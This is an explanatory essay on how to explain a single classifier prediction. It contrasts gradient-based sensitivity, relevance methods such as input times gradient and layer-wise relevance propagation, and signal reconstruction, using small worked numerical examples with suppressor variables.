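# Relevance, sensitivity and input reconstruction as combined explanations of a single classifier prediction

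## One prediction and three questions about it

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs by the object they show or emails into spam and ordinary mail. Engineers adjust a large set of numbers, the weights, on labelled examples until the program's outputs mostly match the labels, rather than writing its rules by hand. The resulting classifier can be very accurate, but nobody, including its builders, can tell from the weights why it classified a particular photograph as "rooster". An explanation of a single prediction is meant to give that reason, usually by marking the parts of the input that mattered.

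Such explanations meet a practical need. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, retell the case of a system for predicting pneumonia deaths that had learned to rate asthmatic patients with heart problems as low-risk. These patients did die less often in the training data, because hospitals kept most of them under strict supervision. A doctor who knew what the model relied on would spot the mistake at once. But an explanation helps only if the doctor knows what its numbers mean, and common methods produce numbers with quite different meanings.

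### Scores, networks and gradients

A classifier takes a list of numbers as input, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image. Each number is called a feature. The classifier uses the features to compute a score, or logit, for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores.

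Explanations usually address a class's score rather than its probability, because the probability can rise just because another class's score falls. Suppose two classes have scores of 2 and 0. The first class then has a probability of 0.88. If the second class's score drops to −2, the first class's probability rises to 0.98, although its own score is still 2. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave this reason for using scores when they generated images typical of a class.

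The simplest classifier is linear. It multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the products to get the score w · x, where x is the list of features and w the list of weights. In a neural network, each unit, or neuron, computes such a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a simple nonlinear function. This is very often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The neurons are arranged in layers, where each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs and the last layer produces the scores.

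A small example network has two input features, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons. Neuron A computes max(0, x₁ − x₂), neuron B computes max(0, x₂ − x₁), and the score is A minus B. For the input (3, 2), A is 1 and B is 0, so the score is 1.

The gradient of the score is a list of slopes, one for each feature. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes when that feature rises slightly and the others stay fixed. Software computes the gradient with a backward pass (backpropagation), which starts at the score and works back to the input, multiplying by the weights along the way. In the small network at (3, 2), the score depends on A with a factor of 1 and on B with a factor of −1. B's sum is negative, so its ReLU outputs zero, small changes in the input do not affect it, and B contributes nothing to the gradient. A's sum is positive, so its ReLU leaves the factor of 1 unchanged. Multiplying that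 factor by A's weights, 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, gives a gradient of (1, −1). The steps are the same in a large image network, where Simonyan and colleagues needed only one backward pass to compute the slopes for every pixel of an image.

As long as the same neurons stay active, a ReLU network computes a weighted sum. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) point out in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks* that for any one input, such a network performs the same operation as a linear model whose weights are the gradient, provided that constant offsets count as extra inputs. This is the main justification for studying explanations on small linear examples, but it is limited because a different input may activate different neurons and so change the weights.

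An attribution method is any method that explains a single prediction by returning one number per feature. The numbers form a map when they are laid out in the shape of the input. For images, the map is usually a heat map, in which each pixel's colour represents its number.

### What one can ask about a prediction

Suppose a classifier has labelled a photograph "rooster". We can ask three questions about this prediction. The first is how the score would change if some part of the photograph changed, which is called sensitivity. The second is how the score as it stands divides among the parts of the photograph, which is called relevance. The third is what pattern in the photograph the model responded to. The answer to the third is a reconstruction, which is a separate picture rather than a set of marks on the original.

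Samek and colleagues show how much sensitivity and relevance can differ with a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. Changing the flower pixels to reveal the hidden part of the bird would most probably raise the score. The score is therefore highly sensitive to those pixels, even though flowers are not evidence of a rooster. The prediction itself rested on the red comb and wattle. The flower example is a thought experiment, not a measurement, but it illustrates well that sensitivity concerns how the score would change for similar pictures, rather than what supported the prediction for this one, which is relevance.

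Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, express the same contrast as two questions about a car detector: "what makes this image more/less a car?" and "what makes this image a car?" They also show how the two are related. In a ReLU network without constant offsets, multiplying each feature's slope by its value gives products that add up exactly to the score. By this measure, a feature is relevant if it is present in the input and the model reacts to it, so a feature with a steep slope but a value of zero has no relevance.

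The third question is what the evidence looked like. The three questions match the three groups in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017), which sorts explanation methods by what they display. Some methods display the function, the operation by which the model extracts its output from the input. The gradient belongs to this group, and so does sensitivity. Others display the attribution, or relevance, which is how much each input dimension contributes to the output. The third group aims to display the signal, the component of the input that caused the network's activations, which is also the aim of reconstruction. According to the paper, the groups "present different information about the network and complement each other".

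They make that claim in passing, in an overview, and do not test it. They spend most of the paper arguing that several popular methods fail to do what methods in their group are supposed to do, even when the model is linear. It is reasonable to be strict here, because in a linear model with data of known origin, we can inspect everything an explanation could refer to. If a method fails there, we have no obvious reason to trust it on a network with millions of weights.

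### A worked example with two features

The example that Kindermans and colleagues use has two features and two hidden quantities. One hidden quantity, y, carries the class: its sign is positive for one class and negative for the other. The other, e, is noise that has nothing to do with the class. The classifier has access to neither of them directly. Its input is

x = (y + e, e),

so x₁ contains the class information with noise on top, and x₂ contains the same noise alone. The example goes back to Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, where x₁ and x₂ are two channels of a brain recording. The noise might be the patient's heartbeat, which one channel picks up together with the brain activity of interest and the other picks up by itself.

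A linear model with weights w = (1, −1) solves the task perfectly. It subtracts x₂ from x₁, which gives (y + e) − e = y. The small network described above computes the same score with its two neurons. Such a weight vector is called the filter in this literature because it extracts the wanted quantity from the mixture.

Suppose two inputs from the same class both have y = 1, but the noise is 2 in one and −1 in the other.

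| | y = 1, e = 2 | y = 1, e = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (3, 2) | (0, −1) |
| Score | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitivity (gradient) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Relevance (input times gradient) | (3, −2) | (0, 1) |
| Signal | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The sensitivity is the gradient, which for a linear model is the filter. Raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the score by 0.1, and raising x₂ by 0.1 lowers it by the same amount, so x₁ and x₂ matter equally, in opposite directions. Because the filter doesn't depend on the input, the sensitivity would be the same for an input with a different amount of noise or from the other class.

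By contrast, relevance, computed here as input times gradient, changes between the two inputs, even though they have the same class and score and differ only in noise. For (3, 2), the shares are 3 and −2, which add up to the score of 1, and x₂ counts heavily against the class. For (0, −1), the shares are 0 and 1, which also add up to 1, but x₂ now receives the whole score and x₁ receives nothing, even though only x₁ contains information about the class.

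Writing the shares in terms of y and e shows why. Input times gradient gives (y + e, −e), or (y, 0) + (e, −e). The second part sums to zero, so the noise doesn't affect the score. But it does change each share, and when it is strong it outweighs the signal. Kindermans and colleagues attribute the speckled look of many relevance maps to this effect, and they prefer to divide up only the signal. Other propagation rules, which pass the score back layer by layer, split it differently.

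The signal is the part of the input that carries y. Here it is y times (1, 0), which is (1, 0) for both inputs. The rest is the distractor, which is (2, 2) for one input and (−1, −1) for the other. The filter cancels it, because 2 − 2 and −1 + 1 are both zero.

Each row of the table can be checked in a different way. For the sensitivity at (3, 2), increasing x₂ slightly lowers the score. For the relevance, setting x₂ to zero, the baseline used for comparison here, raises the score from 1 to 3, so the presence of x₂ contributed −2. The check for the signal uses the process that generated the data instead of the classifier. Switching the class from y = 1 to y = −1 with the noise held at 2 moves the input from (3, 2) to (1, 2), so only x₁ changes. All three rows are correct, but they treat x₂ differently. It matters as much as x₁ in the gradient, its relevance depends on the noise, and it is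 not part of the signal.

### Why the filter differs from the pattern

The pattern is the direction (1, 0), along which the data move when the model's output moves. Haufe and colleagues explain that it differs from the weights because a filter must respond to the signal and ignore everything else. If the filter only had to respond to the signal, the best choice would be the pattern itself. The need to ignore the noise pulls the filter towards a direction at right angles to the noise. Many people expect the pattern and the weights to agree because they assume that a large weight marks a feature with a lot of the wanted information, and Haufe and colleagues wrote their paper to correct this belief among brain researchers.

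In the example, noise pushes the input along the direction (1, 1), since a rise in e raises x₁ and x₂ together. The filter (1, −1) is at right angles to that direction. If the noise reached x₂ at double strength, so that x = (y + e, 2e), the filter would have to be (1, −½). At half strength it would be (1, −2), which puts twice as much weight on the noise-only feature as on the feature that contains the class. If the noise entered x₂ with its sign reversed, the filter would be (1, 1). The pattern is (1, 0) in every case. The size and even the sign of the weight on x₂ depend on how the noise is mixed into the two features, and give no information about the class.

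It follows that no amount of staring at the weights will reveal the pattern. Take the input (3, 2) once more. One can split it into a signal (1, 0) and a distractor (2, 2). One can equally well split it into (0, −1) and (3, 3). In both cases the filter returns 1 for the supposed signal and 0 for the supposed distractor, so the model by itself gives no ground for preferring either. What settles the matter is the data. Haufe and colleagues prove that, if whatever the pattern leaves unexplained has to be uncorrelated with the model's output, only one pattern is possible. For a model with a single output y it is

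a = cov(x, y) / var(y).

The covariance cov(x, y) measures how much each feature and the output rise and fall together over the whole dataset, and the variance var(y) measures how much the output varies. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the average change in each feature per unit change in the output.

We can check this on a dataset of four equally frequent inputs, one for each combination of y = 1 or −1 and e = 2 or −1. The inputs with y = 1 are (3, 2) and (0, −1), and those with y = −1 are (1, 2) and (−2, −1). Because y averages to zero, the covariance of a feature with y is the average of their product. For x₁ this is (3 + 0 − 1 + 2) / 4 = 1, and for x₂ it is (2 − 1 − 2 + 1) / 4 = 0. The variance of y is 1, so the formula gives a = (1, 0), which is the correct pattern.

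The covariance cov(x, y) also equals the covariance matrix of the features multiplied by w. The filter and pattern would agree if all features were uncorrelated and varied by the same amount, because multiplying by that matrix would then only rescale w. According to Haufe and colleagues, real brain recordings hardly ever have uncorrelated channels. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not independent either, so there is little reason to expect the filter and pattern to agree for images.

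Which of the two vectors a person needs depends on the task. Haufe and colleagues contrast a surgeon, who must know where in the brain a function resides before cutting, with the builder of a brain-computer interface, who only has to decode a patient's intention as accurately as possible. The builder needs the filter, but a surgeon who relied on it might cut in the wrong place and miss the right one.

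### Suppressors

The feature x₂ is a suppressor, meaning that it has no statistical link to the class but a model uses it to cancel noise in other features. In the four inputs above, x₂ is 2 half the time and −1 half the time in each class, so a classifier that had only x₂ could do no better than guess. The feature x₁ is 3 or 0 in the positive class and 1 or −2 in the negative class, so no single cut-off on x₁ gets more than three of the four right. The difference x₁ − x₂ gets all four right because subtracting x₂ removes the noise from x₁.

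The same thing happens in less tidy data. In another example by Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ on average in x₁ but not in x₂, and the noise in the two features is correlated. The class correlates at 0.83 with x₁ and 0.04 with x₂. The best linear combination gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁ and reaches a correlation of 0.92. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analysed a general case of this kind, with normally distributed noise, in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. The optimal weight on the suppressor is zero only if the noise in the two features is uncorrelated. The gradient therefore nearly always marks the suppressor as important, while the pattern always gives it zero.

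Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, imagine a disease that is equally common in men and women and a blood marker that indicates it. The marker's normal level differs between the sexes, so a good model will improve its diagnoses by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees sex highlighted in the explanation may well conclude that the disease is related to sex. That conclusion is wrong, even though the highlighting accurately shows that the model used that feature.

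Suppressors are easy to confuse with confounders. A confounder influences both a feature and the class, which creates a statistical link between them that may not hold in new data. A watermark on a photograph can be either. If most of the horse pictures in a dataset come from one agency and carry its watermark, the watermark predicts "horse" and a model may rely on it as a shortcut. If watermarks are equally common in every class but sometimes cover part of the animal, they don't predict the class. A model may still benefit from detecting them so that it can remove their effect on the object underneath, as *Feature salience* (2026) describes. A heat map might highlight the watermark in both cases without showing whether the model used it as a shortcut or corrected for it.

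Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should give credit to a suppressor, and about how broadly to define the term. *cc-Shapley* (2026) also applies it to some features that do carry information about the class. In the two-feature example, the disagreement is about x₂. Someone debugging the model needs to know that it depends on x₂, and will want the gradient. Someone checking how this particular score of 1 came about will want to see 3 and −2. A scientist who hopes to learn from the model what distinguishes the classes should be given (1, 0), and would be misled by either of the others. The three explanations answer different questions, and together they describe the prediction more fully than any one of them. It is much less clear that they can be merged, since a single number for x₂ would have to represent −1, −2 and 0 at once.

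## Sensitivity and the effect of changing the input

The −1 that x₂ received in the two-feature example is the slope of the score with respect to x₂, or the partial derivative ∂f/∂x₂, where f is the function that turns an input into a score. This derivative is the usual definition of a feature's sensitivity. Computing it doesn't require choosing a new value for the feature, but it describes only tiny changes, and the changes people care about are often large.

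### From slopes to maps

Together, the slopes predict the effect of any small change to the input. The first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near one point by a linear function. If the features change by d₁, d₂ and so on, it gives

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + (∂f/∂x₁) d₁ + (∂f/∂x₂) d₂ + …

Neuron A in the small network computes max(0, x₁ − x₂). At (3, 2) its output is 1, and its slopes with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 1 and −1. By the formula, raising x₂ by 0.5 lowers the output to 0.5, which is correct. For a rise of 3, the formula gives −2, but the true output is 0 because the neuron switches off once x₂ reaches 3.

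Simonyan and colleagues used this expansion to treat an image network as approximately linear near a given photograph. The pixels with the steepest slopes are then the ones that need to change least to affect the score most. To draw the map, they took the absolute value of each slope. Each pixel in a colour image has one slope each for red, green and blue, and they kept the largest of the three absolute values.

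Other versions keep the sign of the slopes or square them. Suppose two features have slopes of 3 and −1. Their absolute values are 3 and 1, and their squares are 9 and 1, so squaring raises the first feature's share of the total from 75% to 90%. The ranking stays the same, but the map looks more concentrated. The squares add up to the squared length of the gradient, which is 10 here, so Montavon and colleagues conclude that squared slopes divide up the local variation of the score and not the score itself.

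Whether to keep the slope's sign depends on the data. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give the example of handwritten digits that are always white on black, where a positive slope means that more ink at that spot would make the image more like the digit. In photographs, a ball may be darker or lighter than its background, so the same kind of evidence can produce slopes of either sign. Smilkov and colleagues found absolute values clearer for photographs, but a map of absolute values doesn't show whether brightening or darkening a pixel would raise the score.

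Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, had already proposed signed slopes as explanations for single predictions, and they tested them on a classifier that predicted whether a compound causes mutations. The epoxide group, which is found in many toxic compounds, had a positive slope in almost all the compounds that contained it, meaning that it raised the predicted risk. The exception was steroids, where its slope was almost always just below zero. Chemists had known since 1983 that epoxides don't raise this risk in steroids, but nobody had given the classifier that rule. An importance score averaged over all compounds would not have shown the exception.

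For images, Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the pixels with steep slopes lie on the object. They used the map to pick out likely object and background pixels, let a colour-based program extend these to a full outline, and drew a box around the result. In a 2013 competition, this method located objects with an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, even though their network had never been trained to do so. The slopes evidently carry some information about position, although the colour-based program also contributed to the result.

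Steep slopes also occur well away from the object. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) discusses a photograph of a scooter in which the empty street has high sensitivity. The map marks the pixels where a change would raise or lower the scooter score. As with the flowers in front of the rooster, the paper explains the high sensitivity by saying that a change there, in this case adding motorbike-like shapes, would raise the score. This explanation goes further than the slopes allow, because painting a motorbike onto the street changes many pixels by large amounts and the Taylor expansion only covers small changes. A steep slope shows that slightly brightening or darkening the street would move the score, but finding out what a motorbike would do requires painting it in and running the classifier again.

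### Saturation

A feature can have a slope of zero even though the score depends on it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) illustrates this with a network that has one feature and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The score is 0 at x = 0, rises with x to 1 at x = 1, and then stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raised the score from 0 to 1. The score has saturated, meaning that increasing the feature further no longer changes it.

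Zero is still the correct sensitivity to small changes, since moving x from 2 to 1.9 or 2.1 doesn't change the output. But x may still have contributed to the prediction. Measuring that contribution requires comparing the input with a distant one, the baseline, as Integrated Gradients and other relevance methods do. The result then depends on the baseline, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. Here, x accounts for a rise of 1 when the baseline is 0, but for no change when the baseline is 1.

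Baehrens and colleagues found the same problem at the centre of a cluster of data points, where the probability of the class peaked and all slopes were zero. They suggested using second derivatives, which measure how sharply the peak curves in each direction. These show which feature matters, but not whether raising or lowering it would help. In the ReLU example, the second derivatives are also zero, because the score is completely flat around x = 2.

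Explaining the probability instead of the score adds another way to saturate. With two classes, the slope of the first class's probability p₁ is

∂p₁/∂xᵢ = p₁ (1 − p₁) (∂S₁/∂xᵢ − ∂S₂/∂xᵢ),

where S₁ and S₂ are the two scores. Suppose S₁ is simply x₁ and S₂ is simply x₂, and the input is (2, 0). The gradient of S₁ is (1, 0). The probability is 0.88, and its gradient is about (0.105, −0.105). The feature x₂ now appears in the map with the same strength as x₁, although it has no effect on S₁, because raising it helps the competing class. At (10, 0) the classifier is almost certain, and both slopes shrink to about 0.00005 in size. A probability map thus shows what separates the class from its rivals, and it fades as the classifier becomes more confident. With more than two classes, the formula subtracts an average of all the classes' slopes, weighted by their probabilities.

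### Noisy gradients and SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of deep networks usually show bright pixels scattered over the image for no visible reason. This may be partly because ReLUs switch on and off. The gradient is a sum over all paths from the input to the score through active neurons, so it changes abruptly whenever a neuron switches.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, calculated how similar the gradients at two inputs are in a network with random weights. They assumed that each input activates half the neurons in every layer, and that a quarter of the neurons are active for both. Each layer then halves the share of active paths the two inputs have in common, so the correlation between their gradients falls to 1/2^L after L layers. For ten layers this is about 0.001, so the gradient at one input gives almost no information about the gradient at the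 other. The correlation falls much more slowly in residual networks, where each layer adds its result to its input. With suitable rescaling, it falls roughly as 1/√L.

This result describes networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken as training proceeds. It also assumes inputs that activate rather different sets of neurons, which two nearly identical photographs would not do. Smilkov and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a trained network. They moved from a photograph to a copy with noise too faint for a person to notice and recorded the slopes for one pixel along the way. The slopes changed strongly, even though the network classified every image on the path correctly. This example covers only one pixel, so it does not show how common the effect is.

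If slopes fluctuate this much, a local average should be more informative than the slope at one exact point. SmoothGrad computes such an average. It makes n copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to each, computes the gradient for every copy, and takes the mean:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + noise)

Here ∇f is the gradient. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and they saw little improvement beyond 50 copies.

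In the saturated example at x = 2, a noisy copy has a slope of 1 if the noise pushes it below 1, and a slope of 0 otherwise. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 pushes 16% of the copies below 1, so SmoothGrad returns 0.16. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it returns 0.02. The method picks up some of the influence that the plain gradient misses, but how much depends on the noise level. It estimates the gradient of a different function, the average score over noisy versions of the input.

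Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and found the smoothed maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients. They judged this by eye because nobody knows what the correct map is, and they call their explanation of the noise a conjecture. If the network does rely on scattered pixels, smoothing would remove accurate information. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes it as uncertain whether the noise reflects the model or the method, but still smooths its maps with about 50 noisy copies. In cosmology, *Interpreting Cosmological Information from Neural Networks in the Hydrodynamic Universe* (Lahiry, Bayer and Villaescusa-Navarro, 2025) found gradient maps "less conclusive" than Integrated Gradients for a network that estimates properties of the universe from simulated maps of matter. It blamed noise and saturation and dropped the gradient maps from the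 rest of the analysis.

### Removing part of the input

High sensitivity doesn't reliably show where a large change to the input would most affect the score. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) replaced small squares of each image with random pixels, starting with the most sensitive squares. For one set of photographs, this lowered the score less than replacing squares in random order. For another set, similar to the classifier's training data, it at first lowered the score clearly more than random order did. They suspect that sensitivity is unreliable for images unlike the network's training data.

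The obvious alternative is to make the large change and measure the result. Occlusion replaces one region of the input, runs the classifier again, and credits the region with the drop in the score:

change = f(x) − f(x with the region replaced)

A positive value means that the region supported the class. In the saturated example, replacing x = 2 with 0 gives a change of 1, so occlusion detects the influence that the gradient misses. For images, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the class score at each position, as Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) recount in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*. The method works without access to the network's weights, but the network must be run separately for every position of the square.

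Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, fails when features can substitute for each other. If the score is max(x₁, x₂) and the input is (1, 1), setting either feature to 0 leaves the score at 1. Occlusion therefore assigns 0 to both features, although setting both to 0 would reduce the score to 0. With min(x₁, x₂), setting either feature to 0 reduces the score from 1 to 0, so each feature receives 1 and the two add up to twice the score. A classifier that recognises a face from either eye would behave like the first example, and an occlusion map made with a small square could show no relevance at either eye. Testing all combinations of features, which is the basis of Shapley values, avoids both problems but requires 2ⁿ runs for n features.

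One also has to decide what "removed" means, since a classifier needs a value for every feature. Baehrens and colleagues describe earlier work that retrained the classifier without the feature. This avoids choosing a value, but it shows how a different classifier behaves. Filling in a neutral value takes less computation. Zintgraf and colleagues' prediction difference analysis replaces the feature with random samples and averages the results. The samples come either from the same position in other images or from a distribution based on the surrounding pixels.

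These choices matter even for the linear model x₁ − x₂. The table shows the changes at the input (3, 2), using the dataset from the previous section: (3, 2), (0, −1), (1, 2) and (−2, −1).

| Replacement for the removed feature | Change for x₁ | Change for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | −2 |
| Its lowest value in the dataset | 5 | −3 |
| Its average in the dataset | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Samples from all four inputs | 2.5 | −1.5 |
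| Samples from inputs that match on the other feature | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the only input with x₁ = 3 also has x₂ = 2, so the sample restores the original value of x₂. The suppressor x₂ therefore gets no credit, and the result (1, 0) equals the signal. The match is exact only because the dataset is tiny and x₁ fully determines the noise in it. But it shows that a replacement that preserves how features vary together can change the explanation from "x₂ counts heavily against the class" to "x₂ contributes nothing", with the same classifier and input.

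### How the replacement decides the result

Schlegel and Hänsch measured the effect of such choices on a network that detects floods by labelling every pixel of a satellite radar image as water or background. Water usually appears dark in these images because it sends back a weak echo. To explain a prediction, they replaced one patch at a time and recorded the average change in the probability of water across the rest of the area the network had labelled as water.

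The comparison covered five replacements for an image patch: the lowest value in the image channel, the average of the background, a random value typical of the patch's surroundings, a patch from another image, and the patch's own pixels in shuffled order. The patches measured 32 by 32 pixels in images of 512 by 512 pixels.

When patches were replaced with the lowest value, almost every patch seemed to support the prediction of water, and background patches did so more than water patches. The replacement itself probably caused this, because a very dark patch resembles water and replacing dry land with one adds something like a false lake. The average background, the local random value and the patch from another image gave broadly similar maps. Most of the dataset is background, so all three tend to replace a patch with something like dry land.

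Shuffling the pixels gave maps that highlighted shorelines, because it keeps the brightness values and destroys only their arrangement. For one group of images, with wide rivers and a lot of water, the signs in the maps depended on the replacement, although the network and its predictions were the same. When the average background was the replacement, water supported the prediction and land counted against it. Shuffling the pixels reversed both signs.

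Schlegel and Hänsch also tried patches of 8 by 8 and 128 by 128 pixels. Larger patches received larger values because they change more of the image, but a large patch over a narrow river also covers its banks, and its single value combines the effects of both. Small patches show more detail but take far longer to compute. They are also less likely to cover two features that can replace each other, which brings back the problem of max(x₁, x₂).

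To test which maps were faithful, they deleted regions in the order each map ranked them and tracked how well the predicted water still matched the true water. If a map ranks the important regions first, the match should collapse early. No replacement was best throughout. For maps made with the lowest value, the match stayed close to 0.8 at first and often collapsed only after most of the background was gone. For maps made with the average background, the result depended on the scene. The match fell to about 0.3 within the first 10% of deletions in images with only tiny spots of water, but declined slowly in three of the five groups of images.

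This test has the same weakness as the maps it evaluates, because deleting a region means replacing it with something. When Schlegel and Hänsch first used random noise, the network classified the deleted regions as water. They then replaced water with average background and background with average water. But turning water pixels into background is bound to lower the predicted water, so the test favours any map that ranks water first. They acknowledge that maps from shuffled pixels may score well for the wrong reason. The test also covers only 44 images and one network, and the five groups came from reading a scatter plot by eye. The sign reversal is stronger evidence than the ranking because it doesn't depend on the deletion test.

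What a map measures therefore depends on how the pixels are replaced. Filling a stretch of river with background tests whether the network would still detect a flood if that stretch were dry land, while shuffling the pixels tests whether it needs an unbroken shoreline. The two maps can have opposite signs without contradicting each other, but readers can't interpret a map published without its replacement method.

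## Relevance and the division of the score

A feature's relevance is its share of the score. Shares have to add up to a fixed total, and researchers call this requirement completeness. For relevances R₁ to Rₙ, it takes one of two forms:

R₁ + … + Rₙ = f(x)

R₁ + … + Rₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

In the second form, x′ is the baseline. Papers on neural networks often call the first form conservation. Slopes and occlusion don't have this property. The slopes of the linear model x₁ − x₂ add up to 0 whatever the score is, and occlusion gave the features of max(x₁, x₂) a total of 0 when the score was 1.

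Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, also expect the sign of a relevance value to be meaningful. If a classifier separates urban photographs from all others, buildings and cars should get positive relevance and trees negative relevance.

Completeness alone is a weak requirement. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) describes two maps that satisfy it for any classifier. One spreads the score evenly over all pixels, and the other gives the whole score to the first pixel. Neither explains the prediction, so an attribution method needs a further principle for dividing the score.

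### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides the score one layer at a time. It first sets the relevance of the output neuron equal to the score. It then splits each neuron's relevance among the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed to that neuron's sum, and repeats this until it reaches the input. The contribution of neuron j to neuron k is j's output aⱼ times the weight wⱼₖ between them. The basic rule, also known as LRP-0, is

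Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σₗ aₗwₗₖ) Rₖ

The fraction is j's share of the sum in neuron k. The sum over k adds up what j receives from all the neurons above it.

Consider a network with two features, two hidden neurons and the score h₁ − h₂, where

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

For the input (1, 2), h₁ is 3, h₂ is 1 and the score is 2. The basic rule works backwards from that 2:

1. The hidden neurons contribute 3 and −1 to the score, so h₁ receives a relevance of 3 and h₂ a relevance of −1.
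2. The features contribute 1 and 2 to h₁. Its relevance of 3 therefore splits into 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂.
3. The features contribute −1 and 2 to h₂, whose sum is 1. Its relevance of −1 splits into (−1/1) × (−1) = 1 for x₁ and (2/1) × (−1) = −2 for x₂.
4. Adding up gives 1 + 1 = 2 for x₁ and 2 − 2 = 0 for x₂.

The result is (2, 0), the same as input times gradient. Both neurons are active, so the score near this input is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₂ − x₁) = 2x₁, and its gradient is (2, 0). The two methods always agree in ReLU networks without constant offsets.

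The score depends on x₂ even though x₂ has a relevance of 0. Setting x₂ to 0 switches h₂ off and reduces h₁ to 1, so the score falls from 2 to 1. The relevance doesn't reflect this drop because the basic rule divides each sum at its current value, without accounting for the point at which a neuron switches off.

### Rules that shift the shares

The basic rule has practical problems. When the contributions to a neuron almost cancel, the rule divides by a number close to zero. In deep networks it also inherits the noise of the gradient. The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum:

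Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / (Σₗ aₗwₗₖ + ε)) Rₖ

The added term absorbs some of the relevance, so the shares no longer add up to the score. With ε = 1, far larger than any practical value, the example network gives shares of (0.83, 0.33), which sum to 0.83 less than the score. Most of the effect comes from reducing relevance by different proportions at different neurons. At h₂, where the contributions −1 and 2 partly cancel, ε halves the relevance passed on, while at h₁ it removes only a quarter. The rule therefore has the strongest effect on neurons whose inputs are weak or cancel each other.

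The positive-only rule ignores negative contributions. Only h₁ contributes positively to the score, so it receives the full score of 2. Its inputs contributed 1 and 2, so x₁ receives 0.67 and x₂ receives 1.33. This is the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0. In general, the αβ rule distributes α times a neuron's relevance over the positive contributions from its inputs and −β times its relevance over the negative ones, with α − β = 1.

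The gamma rule multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ before calculating the shares. With γ = 0 it is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches the positive-only rule.

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 1.17 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 2 |
| Positive-only | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |

Three of the four rules satisfy completeness exactly, but they differ on which feature matters more. The basic rule subtracts x₂'s contribution through h₂ from its contribution through h₁. The positive-only rule traces what activated the neuron that supports the class and leaves out the evidence against the class. Both describe the same calculation accurately, and the total of 2 gives no reason to prefer either.

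The positive-only rule does not solve the suppressor problem, although it can appear to. For the linear model x₁ − x₂ at (3, 2), it gives (1, 0), which equals the signal, but only because the noise is positive there. At (0, −1), where the signal is also (1, 0) but the noise is negative, it gives (0, 1).

Samek and colleagues recommend different rules for different layers. They reserve the basic rule for simple functions, such as the very top layers of an image network. They use the epsilon rule in the upper layers and the gamma or αβ rule in the convolutional layers below, where the effect of each pixel is hard to isolate. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they suggest starting with the positive-only rule in every hidden layer, partly because it has no parameter to set. If a measure of explanation quality is available, they advise trying several combinations of rules and keeping the best, so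 the resulting map depends on that measure as well as on the network.

They also applied LRP to a network that answers questions about pictures of coloured shapes with 93.3% accuracy. For every question, they recorded the three words with the highest relevance. When the question was whether two objects had the same shape, "shape" was the most frequent of these words under both LRP (5,534 times) and occlusion (3,001 times). Under input times gradient, the most frequent were "object", "the" and "thing". LRP's top word makes more sense to a human reader, but the comparison assumes that the network relies on the same words a person would.

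### Root points and deep Taylor decomposition

The rules above began as heuristics. Montavon and colleagues gave several of them a common derivation based on the Taylor expansion. They expand the score around a root point x̃, an input at which the score is zero, so that the whole score remains to be divided:

f(x) ≈ Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ at x̃) × (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

Each term in the sum is the relevance of one feature. A good root point lacks the object but otherwise resembles the input. For a photograph of a building, it might be the same photograph with the building blurred. Pixels that are the same in both images get no relevance.

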